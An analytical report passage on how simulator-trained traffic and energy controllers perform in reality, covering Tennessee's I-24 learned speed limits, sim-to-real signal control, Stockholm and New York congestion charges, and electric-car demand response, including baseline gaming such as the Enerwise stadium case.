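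- The debounce guard removes a single high limit between two lower ones, so that 30, 60, 50 becomes 30, 50, 50.

From 1 January to 8 March 2024, the network ran in shadow mode, computing limits from live data without controlling the signs. Each new version of the software goes through about a month of such testing at Vanderbilt, then an acceptance test in which the team connects it to TDOT's traffic software and works through a checklist of responses. The team had released 16 versions by December 2024. In live operation, TDOT's software checks every limit again before posting it.

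Between March and September 2024, westbound signs with the standard 70 mph maximum displayed the network's choice unaltered in 98.4% of decisions. The share across all 34 westbound signs was 81.3%, because six signs near downtown Nashville have lower maximums. The network was trained as if all signs were alike, so it picks 70 mph at those six whenever traffic is light, and a guard lowers the speed to the sign's maximum. This guard changed 16.1% of decisions, which is close to the six signs' 17.6% share of the westbound total.

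The 98% figure overstates the network's independence. It counts choices that masking had already narrowed, and it includes the quiet hours, when 70 is plainly the right limit. At peak times, the share of decisions left unaltered at standard signs falls to 93.0% westbound and 86.5% eastbound. The speed-matching guard alone changes 11.7% of those eastbound decisions.

### Better warnings

To test the warnings, the team used camera recordings from 15 weekday mornings in June 2024 to calculate how virtual cars would have moved through the traffic. Whenever a virtual car dropped below 30 mph between two signs, the sign before the slowdown should have shown 30. The learned controller got this right in 88.6% of cases, compared with 74.4% for the rule-based system, which ran in shadow mode on the same mornings. False warnings made up 1.6% and 1.7% of their warnings, respectively. This is good evidence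 that the learned controller warns better, because both systems were tested on the same traffic, although the cameras covered only seven of the signs.

The roadside sensors caused about half of the missed warnings. When the team fed the more detailed camera data into the same network, correct warnings rose to 94.0%. The sensors also distorted the evaluation. The controller scored 98.0% when judged by the same radar data it takes as input, because that check misses slowdowns that the radar averages away.

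The team also marked 546 unexpected jams by hand and measured how soon the speed limits changed in response. The learned controller took less than a minute on average, while the rule-based one took 2.15 minutes. The difference of about 1.6 minutes, a 75% reduction, is long enough for a car at 60 mph to pass three signs. Reports of such jams reached the traffic centre's database more than nine minutes after the jams began, and some of the centre's staff now treat an unusual speed limit as a hint to check the cameras.

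Warning accuracy and response delay describe what the signs display, not whether drivers slowed down. The team could measure part of the delay in shadow mode.

### Did the signs prevent crashes?

The signs started in June 2023. Comparing the year before with the year after, the team credits the variable limits with a 26% fall in the crash rate and a 50% fall in secondary crashes (those that result from an earlier crash).

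| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limits lowered, or would have been | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Limits at their maximum | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Both together | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The 26% appears to be the sum of the 14% fall and the 12% rise. The total number of crashes hardly changed while traffic grew by 6.6%, so crashes per vehicle fell by 5% to 6%. Crashes in free-flowing traffic have different causes from crashes at the back of a queue, so the two need not rise and fall together, and the crashes at maximum limits may not show how the road would have fared without the system. If they do, the right calculation is to divide one ratio by the other, which gives a fall of 24%.

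Chance could explain the 14% fall. It corresponds to about 190 crashes in a year instead of 221. If crashes happen independently, the 95% interval runs from a fall of 29% to a rise of 4%. The interval for the 24% figure runs from 2% to 41%, so it barely excludes zero. Secondary crashes fell from about 86 to 43, which is much harder to attribute to chance. But real crashes cluster on bad days, so these intervals are too narrow.

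The way the team sorted the crashes is a bigger worry. For the year after, it checked whether the nearest sign had shown a lowered limit. For the year before, when there were no signs, it ran old sensor data through the algorithm to estimate what signs would have shown. If the two methods sort crashes slightly differently, they create a spurious fall in one row and a spurious rise in the other. Moving about 31 of the later year's 508 crashes between the rows would nearly eliminate both changes. The old data are also weak. Gu and Han (2025), in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, found them too limited to give a full picture of earlier traffic and used another source for travel times.

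Signs that close individual lanes also went live on the same day as the speed limits. TDOT reports that crews cleared incidents 20% faster, which would leave less time for secondary crashes even without the new speed limits. Evaluations that use other data and periods find smaller effects. Gu and Han estimate that secondary crashes fell by 13.8%, and TDOT reports that primary crashes fell by 7% while traffic grew by 8%.

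A comparison with similar roads would help. On I-95 in Virginia, crashes fell by 2% after variable limits began but rose by 20% on similar sections without variable limits, according to a presentation to the state's Commonwealth Transportation Board. A later summary, USDOT's *A Variable Speed Limit System Implemented on a 15-Mile Section of I-95* (2026), reports a 22% fall in the rate of fatal and injury crashes. The I-24 team mentions that crashes rose on nearby roads but gives no figures.

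Even if the I-24 signs prevented crashes, these numbers provide little evidence of how much learning helped. The learned controller ran for only 104 of the 366 days in the "after" year, and the rule-based system ran for the rest. TDOT (2023) had already counted 25% fewer crashes (204 instead of 272) in the signs' first two months, when the rule-based system was still controlling them. To isolate the effect of learning, TDOT could have alternated the two algorithms week by week and compared the crashes. The department was reluctant to withhold possible benefits from the public, but the signs would have kept working throughout such a test.

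Others tend to omit these conditions when they repeat the result. USDOT's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) attributes a 14% reduction in crashes on the corridor to the system, but that figure covers only crashes that happened while speed limits were lowered.

### How drivers responded

Gu and Han compared traffic speeds with the posted limits between September 2023 and April 2024. Compliance was nearly perfect in the slow lane and lowest in the fast lane, especially among morning commuters heading into Nashville. The high measured compliance is consistent with the 5% compliance assumed in training, because a car in a jam stays under a 40 mph limit whether or not the driver has read it. Speed matching inflates the measured rate further because it sets the limit by rounding up the current traffic speed.

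Gu and Han warn that commuters may get used to breaking the speed limits if nobody enforces them. The learned controller would still post sensible limits, because it doesn't depend on many drivers obeying them, but those limits won't prevent crashes if drivers have learned to ignore them. A simulator with a fixed compliance rate cannot show whether drivers will develop this habit.

Little of the simulated gain in mobility has appeared on the road. Average westbound travel time at peak hours fell from 32.5 minutes in the year to June 2024, mostly under the rule-based system, to 31.4 minutes the following year, under the learned one. That is an improvement of less than 4%, compared with 58.6% in the simulator, though the two measures differ and travel times can change from year to year for many reasons. Gu and Han also found that peak congestion starts 20 to 30 minutes earlier than before the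 signs were installed and lasts 30 to 60 minutes longer. They attribute this to the system's cautious settings, but the 10.3% growth in westbound traffic could have had the same effect.

Estimates of the overall benefit vary just as widely. TDOT calculates $4.98 in benefits for every dollar spent, and Gu and Han calculate $1.13. Both figures include the signs and other equipment, so neither isolates the return on replacing rules with a neural network.

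### Traffic signals and the second simulator

Traffic signals control drivers more tightly than speed limits do. Nearly everyone stops at a red light, so a poor signal policy creates queues at once, and any policy's success depends directly on how fast real traffic moves off when the light turns green. Müller and Sabatelli (2023), in *Bridging the Reality Gap of Reinforcement Learning based Traffic Signal Control*, list ways a simulated junction can differ from a real one. Real drivers may leave different gaps between vehicles, accelerate differently or be less patient. Traffic volumes change as shops and schools open or close, maps put stop lines in the wrong place, and cameras miss vehicles in the dark or rain.

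*Domain randomisation* tries to make a policy robust to such differences by varying the simulator during training:

1. The developers choose the parameters they are unsure about and give each a plausible range.
2. At the start of each training run, the simulator draws new values from those ranges.
3. The learning algorithm maximises the average reward over all the draws, so the policy cannot specialise in one version of the junction.
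4. The developers deploy the policy without further training, hoping that the real junction behaves like one of the versions it has met.

Müller and Sabatelli trained a signal controller for a junction in Lemgo, Germany, in a randomised simulator. They varied traffic between 85% and 118% of its normal volume and let the detectors miss up to 6% of vehicles. A separate unit, programmed by traffic engineers, blocked any signal change that would break the safety rules. They then tested the controller in a second simulator, which stood in for the real junction and had a more accurate map and a different model of driving. There, the policy trained with randomisation had average queues of 10.0 metres, compared with 13.7 metres for one trained without it, and vehicle waiting times were a third shorter.

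The researchers also tried meta-learning, which trains a policy to adapt quickly to new conditions. The resulting policy shortened the queues a little more but made pedestrians wait about 40% longer. It scored better on the reward the researchers had chosen, though pedestrians might not consider it an improvement.

Randomisation covers busy and quiet days, but the traffic volume in each run does not depend on what the controller does. The policy is never trained on a junction that becomes busier because its signals have improved, as road A did in the two-road town. Randomising over wider ranges would not fix this, because the simulator would still leave out how the signals affect people's decision to drive.

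*Grounded action transformation* uses data from the real junction to correct the simulator. Turnau, Da and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation*, describe the procedure and extend it to several junctions:

1. Train a policy in the simulator, run it in the real environment, and record each situation, the action taken and what happened next.
2. Fit a *forward model* to these records. It predicts what a given action would lead to in reality.
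3. Fit an *inverse model* to data from the simulator. It finds the action that would bring about a given outcome there.
4. Resume training in the simulator. Each time the policy picks an action, the forward model predicts the real outcome, and the inverse model finds the simulated action that comes closest to it. The simulator carries out this substitute.
5. Update the policy on the results, and repeat with fresh data.

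Suppose the policy gives a long queue a green light, and the forward model predicts that on a wet road the queue will barely shrink. The inverse model might then substitute a signal setting that leaves the queue almost as long. The policy learns that green lights clear less traffic than the simulator predicted, without anyone having to rewrite it.

With several junctions, each prediction also depends on what the neighbouring signals do. If two neighbouring signals replace their actions at the same moment, each correction is based on an action the other has just dropped. Turnau and colleagues therefore correct only some junctions at a time, either in a fixed pattern or at random.

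Their "real" environment is a second simulator, in which cars accelerate and brake more slowly to imitate rain or snow. The table shows average travel times for the random version.

| Junctions and weather | Training simulator | Second simulator, uncorrected | Second simulator, corrected | Share of the gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, rain | 121 s | 310 s | 263 s | 25% |
| 3, snow | 121 s | 473 s | 456 s | 5% |
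| 16, rain | 327 s | 486 s | 467 s | 12% |
| 16, snow | 327 s | 593 s | 566 s | 10% |

The method narrowed the gap in all four cases, but most of it remained. Part of the gap is probably impossible to close, because cars that accelerate slowly take longer under any signals. The comparison does not include a policy trained directly in the second simulator, which would have shown how much of the gap was avoidable. The corrected results are also somewhat optimistic, because Turnau and colleagues picked the best of up to 300 rounds of training by its travel time in the "real" environment. A city could hardly try out hundreds of policies on its streets.

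On a real street, this kind of correction could capture some adaptation, because the forward model is trained on the behavior of people living with the current policy. But the model predicts only one step ahead. If the signals led drivers to change their routes over several weeks, the model's data would include the extra cars at the junction, but its predictions would not link them to the signals.

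Müller and Sabatelli wrote in 2023 that no signal controller trained by reinforcement learning had ever run on a real street. That statement is too old to show which cities use one in late 2026. The savings in both experiments come from comparing two policies inside the same second simulator, so they are not measurements of the effect on real traffic.

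## Road charges in Stockholm and New York: forecast, then tried

A congestion charge works only if drivers change their habits, whereas such changes complicate the design of a speed limit or a traffic signal. A model for designing a charge therefore has to predict how drivers will adapt. Stockholm's planners made this prediction before the city tried out a charge in 2006, and researchers have since compared it with what happened.

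The controller in this case is a fixed schedule of charges by time of day, not an AI system, and it does not respond to traffic. The planners tried several designs in a transport model and picked one themselves. Changing the charges takes a decision by the Swedish parliament.

### A model of travel choices

Stockholm's forecast came from Sampers, the Swedish national transport model. West, Börjesson and Engelson (2016), in *Forecasting effects of congestion charges*, describe a later version that covers Gothenburg, Sweden's second city. It works in three steps:

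1. For each of six trip purposes, such as work or recreation, the model predicts how many trips people make, where they go, and whether they drive, take public transport, cycle or walk.
2. It assigns the car trips to roads so that no driver could do better by switching route.
3. The new traffic changes the travel times, which go back into the first step. The cycle repeats until the numbers settle, usually after four rounds.

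The first step uses *logit* models, which give each option a score and make its share of the choices proportional to e raised to that score. If driving and the bus have equal scores, each gets half the trips. If a charge then lowers the score for driving by 0.5, driving's share falls to 38%. Researchers estimated the model from travel surveys done between 1994 and 2001.

In the second step, drivers compare routes by their total cost,

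U = αT + βD + C

where T is the travel time, D the distance, C the charge, α the value of an hour to the driver and β the cost of driving a kilometre. Suppose a driver can avoid a €1.50 charge by driving ten minutes and five kilometres further. If α is €5 an hour and β is €0.05 per kilometre, the detour costs €1.08 and the driver takes it. If α is €10.80 and β is €0.108, the detour costs €2.34 and the driver pays the charge.

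Both pairs of values come from the work on Gothenburg. The modellers got the lower pair from a national survey of hypothetical choices, but with those values the model predicted that most drivers who had an alternative would take a detour, which seemed implausible given what had happened in Stockholm. They took the higher pair from a second survey, about routes between local landmarks. Stockholm's forecast depended much less on these values, because water surrounds the city centre and there are few ways around it.

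In the two-road town, the crudest simulator held each road's share of drivers fixed. Sampers instead holds fixed how much weight people give to time and money, and calculates their choices from that. But the Gothenburg version doesn't let drivers change their hour of travel, and it keeps deliveries and other professional traffic constant.

### The trial

From January 2006, drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor (about €1 to €2) each time they crossed a ring of 18 charging points around Stockholm's inner city, in either direction, up to about €6 a day. The charge applied on weekdays between 6:30 and 18:30. The Social Democrats had promised not to introduce road tolls, but agreed to a trial in return for the Green Party's support in parliament. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014) reports that only 34% of residents supported a permanent charge just before the trial, but 53% did once it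 was running.

The trial ended on 31 July 2006. In a referendum that September, 53% of valid votes were for keeping the charge. The new centre-right government, whose parties had opposed the charge in Stockholm, brought it back permanently in August 2007. By late 2013, support had reached 72%.

### Forecast and outcome

*Accuracy of congestion pricing forecasts* (Eliasson, van Amelsfort and colleagues, 2012) concludes that the model predicted the main changes in behaviour well enough for planners to make the right decisions. The evaluation was not independent, because one of the evaluators had led the design of the charge, but the figures support the conclusion.

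| | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic across the cordon, peak hours | −17% | −19% |
| Traffic across the cordon, all charged hours | −16% | −20% |
| Share of the missing car trips that moved to public transport | About half | About half |
| Public transport passengers | +6% | +4% to +5% |

The model was much less accurate on travel times. Its predictions were close for roads that crossed the cordon, but inside the cordon it underestimated the reduction in delays by 34%, and outside it was completely wrong. Sampers calculates the delay on each road without accounting for queues that spread back from one road to the next. When the bottlenecks at the cordon eased, queues far outside the city shrank too, which the model could not predict. The planners knew about this weakness. They made no forecast of travel times and designed the charge around the amount of traffic at the worst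 bottlenecks.

The good result for traffic volumes may depend on the version of the model. In *The role of volume-delay functions in forecasting and evaluating congestion charging schemes*, Engelson and van Amelsfort (2015) tested a Stockholm model that overestimated the effect on volumes, whereas the original forecast had underestimated it. Both models underestimated the improvement in travel times.

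Revenue was about 14% lower than forecast, mostly because the planners had underestimated how many vehicles would be exempt. Eliasson points out that simple traffic surveys would have prevented this error, which had nothing to do with adaptation.

Without the model, the planners would have expected a much smaller effect. The official target was a reduction of 10% to 15%, and several experts, as well as the modellers themselves, thought the model's larger forecast unrealistic. In surveys before and during the trial, drivers' answers about their own travel implied a reduction of 5% to 10%, but private car trips across the cordon fell by around 30%. Drivers did not notice about three quarters of the change they had made. Many of them crossed the cordon only occasionally, so one trip fewer was easy to overlook.

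### What happened when the charge stopped

Traffic across the cordon had been stable for about 15 years before the trial, apart from a fall of around 5% when a bypass opened in 2004. It dropped as soon as the charge began and settled about 22% below its 2005 level. Traffic returned almost to its old level immediately after the charge ended, then fell to its trial level again when the charge came back a year later.

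Traffic fell, rose and fell again, each time just as the charge changed. Other causes, such as higher fuel prices or a weaker economy, could more easily explain a single fall than this whole pattern. The city had also added bus services as part of the trial, but Eliasson attributes at most 0.1 percentage points of the 22% reduction to them.

In the year without a charge, traffic stayed 5% to 10% below its 2005 level, though roadworks and faulty equipment make the exact figure uncertain. Eliasson thinks the most likely reason is that some drivers had formed new habits during the trial. If so, drivers responded differently to the same price of zero before and after the trial, which contradicts the basic theory of performative prediction, where people's response depends only on the current rule.

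The effect also lasted. Traffic was still 18% below its 2005 level in 2009 and 22% below it in 2013, even though the population and the number of cars had grown. After adjusting for such factors, researchers found that drivers' sensitivity to the charge rose by about a fifth between 2006 and 2009. New drivers used up all the time saved in the two-road town, but in Stockholm they have to pay the charge too, which presumably keeps many of them away.

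### New York

New York has charged drivers to enter Manhattan below 60th Street since 5 January 2025, with a peak charge of $9 for cars. The MTA, which runs the city's public transport and the charge, reports that 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year, a fall of 11%. That is about 73,000 fewer a day, according to 6sqft's *One year of congestion pricing in NYC*.

The MTA's interim figures are harder to compare because they imply different traffic levels without the charge. After six months, the agency reported a fall of 11%, or 67,000 vehicles a day, which implies about 610,000 a day without the charge. At the end of the summer, it reported a fall of 12%, or 87,000 a day, which implies about 725,000. The 87,000 figure probably describes the summer alone, because the total reported with it, 17.6 million fewer vehicles over roughly eight months, averages about 73,000 a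 day.

All these reductions depend on an estimate of how many vehicles would have entered without the charge. According to 2026 slides from the US Transportation Research Board (TRB), the MTA starts from October 2023 traffic and adjusts it for the season. On this basis, daily entries were 8% to 14% lower. The MTA stopped updating the comparison after the first year, so the official series ends in January 2026. New York has not switched its charge off and on again, as Stockholm did, so it lacks that check on whether the charge caused the reductions.

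The 11% fall in entries in the first year shows how drivers responded to a $9 charge, but not whether anyone had forecast it correctly. The MTA's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling Program* notes that, before the charge began, the Federal Highway Administration declared that it would have no significant environmental impact. The fall in entries does not test that conclusion. It can test the traffic forecast in the environmental assessment only if the forecast is for a $9 charge, since a higher charge should deter more drivers, and counts vehicles entering the zone, since the distance driven inside it can fall by a different percentage. The charge is due to rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031, so modellers have two more chances to publish a forecast for a known price and check it.

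New York counts entries over the whole day, while Stockholm counts crossings in both directions during charged hours, so New York's 11% does not mean that its drivers respond half as strongly as Stockholm's. In both cities, congestion fell by more than traffic. Morning rush-hour speeds at New York's crossings rose by an average of 23%, and queuing times in Stockholm fell by 30% to 50%.

### How accurate transport forecasts usually are

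Most transport forecasts concern new roads and railways. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2013) compares forecast and actual traffic for 210 projects completed in 14 countries between 1969 and 1998. A larger study, the National Academies' *Traffic Forecasting Accuracy Assessment Research*, covers 1,291 road projects, nine tenths of which opened in 2003 or later.

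| Projects | Number | Actual traffic compared with forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rail, 1969–1998 | 25, leaving out two outliers | 51% lower on average |
| Road, 1969–1998 | 183 | 9.5% higher on average, and off by more than 20% in half the projects |
| Road, mostly since 2003 | 1,291 | Off by about 17% on average, in either direction |

Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no improvement in forecast accuracy over the 30 years they studied. The National Academies' study found that forecasts improved after the 1990s, when the average error for newly opened roads was 28%. The two results are compatible because most of the projects in the later study opened after the earlier sample ends. Accuracy also varied among agencies, with average errors ranging from 13.7% for the most accurate to 32% for the least accurate.

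Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that ordinary uncertainty could explain the errors in road forecasts, which go in both directions, but not those in rail forecasts. More than nine in ten rail forecasts were too high. A high forecast helps a railway's promoters win approval, and better models would not remove that incentive.

Stockholm's model predicted 84 vehicles for every 100 before the charge, and the actual figure was 80. The error was about 5%, which is excellent by the usual measure. That measure is too lenient for judging a controller, because a forecast of no effect would have been off by 20%, not much worse than the average road forecast. The model predicted a drop of 16 vehicles per 100 and the actual drop was 20, so it missed a fifth of the charge's effect.

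The acceptable error depends on the decision. McCahill (2019) reports in *How reliable are traffic forecasts?* that 95% of the road forecasts were accurate to within half a lane. That is good enough for deciding how wide to build a road, but far too imprecise for evaluating a signal controller that might improve traffic flow by 3%.

### Why the charge forecasts did well

Stockholm's planners had to predict a change in existing traffic, which is easier than predicting how many people will use a road that does not exist yet. Many errors in the model affect the forecasts with and without the charge equally, so they cancel out. In Gothenburg, which introduced a charge in 2013, the model overestimated total traffic by 5% to 7%, and its travel times for some roads were off by a third. But it predicted that peak traffic would fall by 11%, and it fell by 12%.

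Stockholm residents had also been choosing between quicker and cheaper trips for years, and travel surveys recorded their choices. Although nobody there had paid to drive into the centre, the model could treat the charge as one more cost. This worked best for commuters, who mostly switched to public transport. People on shopping or leisure trips can adapt in more ways, such as going somewhere else or combining errands, and the model underestimated the off-peak reduction in traffic in both cities. In Gothenburg, it predicted a 7% reduction and the actual figure was 10%.

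Gothenburg is weaker evidence than Stockholm because West and colleagues evaluated an updated model, run with data for 2013, rather than a pure forecast. They also adjusted the average charge to match what drivers had actually paid. The charge originally assumed was too high because it underestimated the effect of a rule that drivers pay only once for all crossings within an hour. The rule made 45% of crossings free, compared with 30% in the model.

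It probably helped that the rule was easy to understand. Stockholm's charge was the same at every entry point and in both directions, and the press had covered it for years. Lucas thought people's response to a rule was predictable only under such conditions. A price that an algorithm changed every few minutes would not meet those conditions, even if drivers were just as sensitive to cost.

The effect was also large enough to make the errors unimportant. Eliasson concludes, with some qualification, that the planners would not have done anything differently with a perfect forecast. The margin premise therefore held in Stockholm. It would have failed if the planners had expected a reduction of only 3%, because an error of four percentage points would have been larger than the expected reduction.

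Eliasson cautions that the model's weaknesses might have mattered more in a complicated system, with more charging points and prices that varied more finely by time and place. A learning algorithm would probably propose such a system. The planners could disregard travel times they knew were wrong, but an algorithm rewarded for reducing travel time in the same model would have used them to set its prices.

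## Electricity prices and automated charging

Stockholm's drivers had to decide on each trip whether to pay the congestion charge. Electricity companies also vary their prices by time of day, but software now handles much of the response. Owners of electric cars set them once to charge at the cheap rate, and the cars do so every night. The response is strong and reliable, but it means that thousands of cars can start charging in the same minute.

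*Demand response* means changing prices or device settings so that people use less electricity at the peak, when power is expensive and the network is close to its limits. It takes several forms:

- Time-of-use pricing sets a fixed daily schedule of expensive and cheap hours.
- Critical-peak pricing adds a much higher price on a few days a year, which the company announces shortly beforehand.
- A peak-time rebate pays customers on such days for using less than a *baseline*, an estimate of what they would otherwise have used.
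- Managed charging lets the company's software decide when each car charges.

*Household Response to Dynamic Pricing of Electricity* reviews 17 experiments. Time-of-use prices typically cut peak use by 3% to 6%, and critical-peak prices by 13% to 20%.

### When every car waits for the cheap hour

By September 2019, US utilities offered electric-car owners more than fifty different time-of-use rates, according to *Achieving Reliable Coordination of Residential Plug-in Electric Vehicle Charging* (2021). Customers generally respond by scheduling their cars to charge soon after the expensive period ends, as Brattle's *Demonstrating the Full Value of Managed Electric Vehicle Charging* (2026) notes. This reduces demand on power stations in the evening but can overload the local network later that night.

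Bailey, Brown and colleagues tested this in Alberta, Canada (*Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, 2024). They tracked 202 electric cars through an app and randomly assigned them to three groups in July 2023. The owners of 70 cars earned 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour for charging at home between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. or between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., a discount of about 19%. Another 70 cars had managed charging. Their owners earned the same reward at any hour, but the app could change when the car charged as long as it was ready by the departure time they had set. Owners could press a button to charge at once, but then they lost that day's reward. The other 62 cars were a control group with a flat price.

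The last transformer before the customer is the part of the network most at risk, and it often serves fewer than a dozen homes. A few cars can overload it, but Alberta had too few electric cars for this to happen often. The researchers therefore combined real charging data with simulated transformers. They put cars from the same group into sets of ten and treated each set as if it shared a transformer. They then added the typical load of ten homes and drew a transformer capacity between 12 and 24 kW at random for each day.

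| Group | Hours | Change in charging | Change in overload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time-of-use pricing | Peak | −48% | −70% |
| Time-of-use pricing | Off-peak | +54% | +133% |
| Managed charging | Peak | −11% | −66% |
| Managed charging | Off-peak | +13% | −20% |

Overload here means the energy that cars drew beyond the transformer's capacity. For managed charging, only the 66% reduction is statistically significant.

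Time-of-use pricing moved charging out of the evening, as intended, but many cars then started charging when the cheap period opened at 10 p.m., which moved the overload to that time. Peak demand on a ten-car transformer averaged 24% above the control group's under time-of-use pricing and 17% below it under managed charging. This comparison does not depend on the capacities the researchers chose. Managed charging removed two thirds of the evening overload while moving little charging out of the evening, because it mainly kept cars on the same transformer from charging at the same time.

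Bailey and colleagues explain the result with a formula from 1964 for the capacity a transformer needs:

capacity = sum over all homes of (m + λ·K·σ)

Here m is a home's average demand at the peak, σ is how much that demand varies, K is how closely its variation coincides with that of the whole group, and λ is a safety margin. An electric car raises σ, since a home without one rarely draws more than 5 kW and a charger alone can draw 5 to 12 kW. A shared cheap hour raises K. If ten identical homes vary independently, K is 1/√10, or 0.32, and the variable part of the formula totals 3.2λσ. If they all vary together, K is 1 and the total is 10λσ. For 100 homes the totals are 10λσ and 100λσ, so synchronised charging becomes a bigger problem as more homes share the equipment.

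Real neighbours probably behave more alike than ten randomly chosen drivers. When the researchers regrouped the control and time-of-use cars by similarity, overloads became more frequent in both groups, but the extra overload due to pricing stayed about the same. The experiment is less reliable for predicting how often real transformers would overload, because the researchers deliberately drew tight capacities more often than loose ones.

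Bailey and colleagues expect hourly prices that follow the wholesale market to make crowding worse, because cars would charge during fewer cheap hours. Preventing this would require prices that differ between households, which customers and regulators would probably resist.

### A pilot too small to overload the cable

A small trial can miss this problem. Suppose that a feeder, the cable that supplies a neighbourhood, serves 200 homes and can carry 500 kW. At midnight the homes draw 150 kW, and each car charger adds 7 kW, so 50 cars can charge at once. The company runs a pilot with ten cars that all start charging at midnight, which brings the load to 220 kW, less than half the limit. The company then extends the scheme to 120 cars, and the midnight load reaches 990 kW, almost twice the limit.

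The pilot correctly measured how each driver responds to the price but missed the interference between drivers, which has no visible effect until the cable reaches capacity. A simulator that multiplied the pilot's results by twelve without modelling the cable would also miss this interference.

All 120 cars starting together is the worst case, since people plug in on different days and some need little charge. But the feeder reaches its limit when just 42% of them charge at the same time.

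The feeder could still charge every car if a controller paused and restarted them at the right times. At 22 kWh each, about the daily average in the Alberta experiment, 120 cars need 2,640 kWh. If the homes keep drawing 150 kW from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., the spare capacity can deliver 2,800 kWh, which leaves a margin of only 160 kWh. If a cold night added more than 20 kW to the homes' load, the controller would have to leave some cars undercharged or overload the cable. When the Alberta software could not avoid both, it allowed the overload.

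### Raising the baseline

Peak-time rebates meet less resistance than high prices because nobody pays a penalty. However, the company has to estimate how much electricity each customer would have used without the rebate, and it usually bases this estimate on the customer's own recent use. The economist Severin Borenstein describes a typical baseline as the average for the same hours on the previous three working days. Customers who save electricity on those days lower their baseline and therefore their next rebate. On the second day of a heatwave, with a third forecast, saving may not be worthwhile for them. A more efficient air conditioner also lowers the baseline, so the rebate weakens the incentive to buy one.

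Customers can also raise the baseline on purpose. Say a household normally uses 10 kWh in an afternoon, pays 15 cents per kWh and earns a rebate of 65 cents for each kWh it saves. It expects a rebate day and runs its air conditioning harder for three days beforehand, using 12 kWh each afternoon. The extra 6 kWh cost 90 cents. On the rebate day it uses its normal 10 kWh, which counts as a saving of 2 kWh and earns $1.30. The household gains 40 cents, and the company has paid $1.30 even though the household used no less than normal.

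In *Peak-Time Rebates*, Borenstein shows that some customers earn rebates without trying. He compares two imaginary customers who both have a baseline of 50 kWh. One uses 45 kWh on each of two rebate days and earns $6. The other is away on the first day and uses 20 kWh, then uses 70 kWh on the second. The second customer earns $18 for the same average use, because the rebate pays for use below the baseline without charging for use above it.

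*Residential customer response to real-time pricing* (Wolak, 2006) describes a randomised trial of households in Anaheim, California. According to Borenstein, the trial showed that the baseline used to calculate rebates significantly weakens people's incentive to save on the days that determine it, though Borenstein gives no figure. Borenstein adds that Wolak and others found that most of the paid reductions came from people who would have used less anyway. A randomised trial can detect this because the control group shows what customers use without a rebate. *Spillover as a Cause of Bias in Baseline Evaluation Methods*, by Todd, Cappers and colleagues, reports that even the best of the common baseline methods remains biased because customers also change their use outside the rebate hours.

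The best-known case of deliberate inflation involves Baltimore's baseball stadium. Enerwise, a company that pooled reductions from many customers and sold them to the regional grid operator, PJM, had signed up the stadium's public owner. PJM's rules allowed Enerwise to measure a reduction by comparing the load during an event with the load in the surrounding hours. FERC, the US energy regulator, describes what happened in its *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013). Stadium staff testified that Enerwise had told them to switch on everything they could before an event. They turned on the stadium lights and ventilation before a test in August 2009 and shut them down 15 minutes before it began. They also raised the load before three real grid emergencies in 2010, when PJM was already short of power. Witnesses noticed the lights on a day without a game, and PJM alerted FERC.

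Enerwise paid a $780,000 penalty, returned $20,726 plus interest and agreed to invest $500,000 in better metering and automatic controls. It accepted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules. In *Peak-Time Rebates*, Borenstein writes that the stadium turned on the lights to be paid for shutting them off. But the extra load earned no extra money, because Enerwise had exceeded its commitment by a wide margin in 2009, and in 2010 PJM discovered the practice before settling the payments.

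The $20,726 came from a backup generator that Enerwise had counted towards the stadium's reduction, although the stadium could not reliably run it alongside its other generator. For the 2009 test, Enerwise sent an engineer to bypass a sensor so that both would run, then restored the sensor. The stadium passed, but it could not have relied on both generators on any other day that season. PJM let companies schedule their own tests, which gave Enerwise time to prepare.

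FERC (2020) describes a similar case, in which a company called Lincoln routinely ran its own generators. This looked like a reduction when measured against an inflated baseline. FERC's staff recommended a penalty of $4.4 million and the return of about $379,000.

A simulator trained on recorded reductions would reproduce these errors. Its simulated customers would appear to save electricity on event days, and it could match the records closely while overstating the benefit to the grid. Meter readings from before the rebate would not reveal the problem either.

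### Overriding and dropping out

Customers can also refuse to cooperate. In Alberta they rarely did so from day to day, overriding 44 of 5,743 managed home charging sessions (0.8%). An override cost the driver only about 77 cents in lost reward on a typical day, so most drivers presumably did not mind the delay or did not notice it.

But the override rate leaves out cars that dropped out. Of the 70 managed cars, 20 left during the experiment, compared with 9 of the 70 on time-of-use pricing and 3 of the 62 in the control group. Nine of the 20 were Teslas that lost their connection when Tesla's system blocked the app for contacting it too often, and their owners never reset their passwords. Without such cases, the two incentive groups dropped out at similar rates, though Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that the managed drivers may have had less reason to fix the connection. When the researchers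 assumed that every lost car went back to charging like a control car, the reduction in peak overload shrank by 14%. A simulator in which every enrolled car stays connected would leave out this modest loss.

At the end of the experiment, 34 of the 35 control-group owners who answered an offer to join managed charging agreed, and 28 of them were still taking part six months later. These owners had already volunteered for a charging trial, so they were probably more willing than most.

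Thermostats are a harder case than car chargers because people feel a warmer room immediately, whereas a car that charges at 3 a.m. instead of 10 p.m. is still full by morning. In an invented example, a company turns down the air conditioning in 10,000 homes, saving 1 kW in each, or 10 MW in total. If 10% of customers override it on a mild day and 30% on the hottest day, the saving falls from 9 MW to 7 MW when the grid needs it most. However, there is also more cooling to cut on hot days, which could outweigh the extra overrides. The California Energy Commission (2021) found that demand-response events reduced consumption most in spring and summer, especially on hotter days. Another risk is that if all the thermostats return to normal at 7 p.m., the air conditioners start together and create a new peak.

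The California Energy Commission also found that engagement falls over time, and it considers keeping customers active a central challenge for companies. Customers with automation devices made some of the largest reductions. Automation may also reduce fatigue, because the customer doesn't have to respond to each event.

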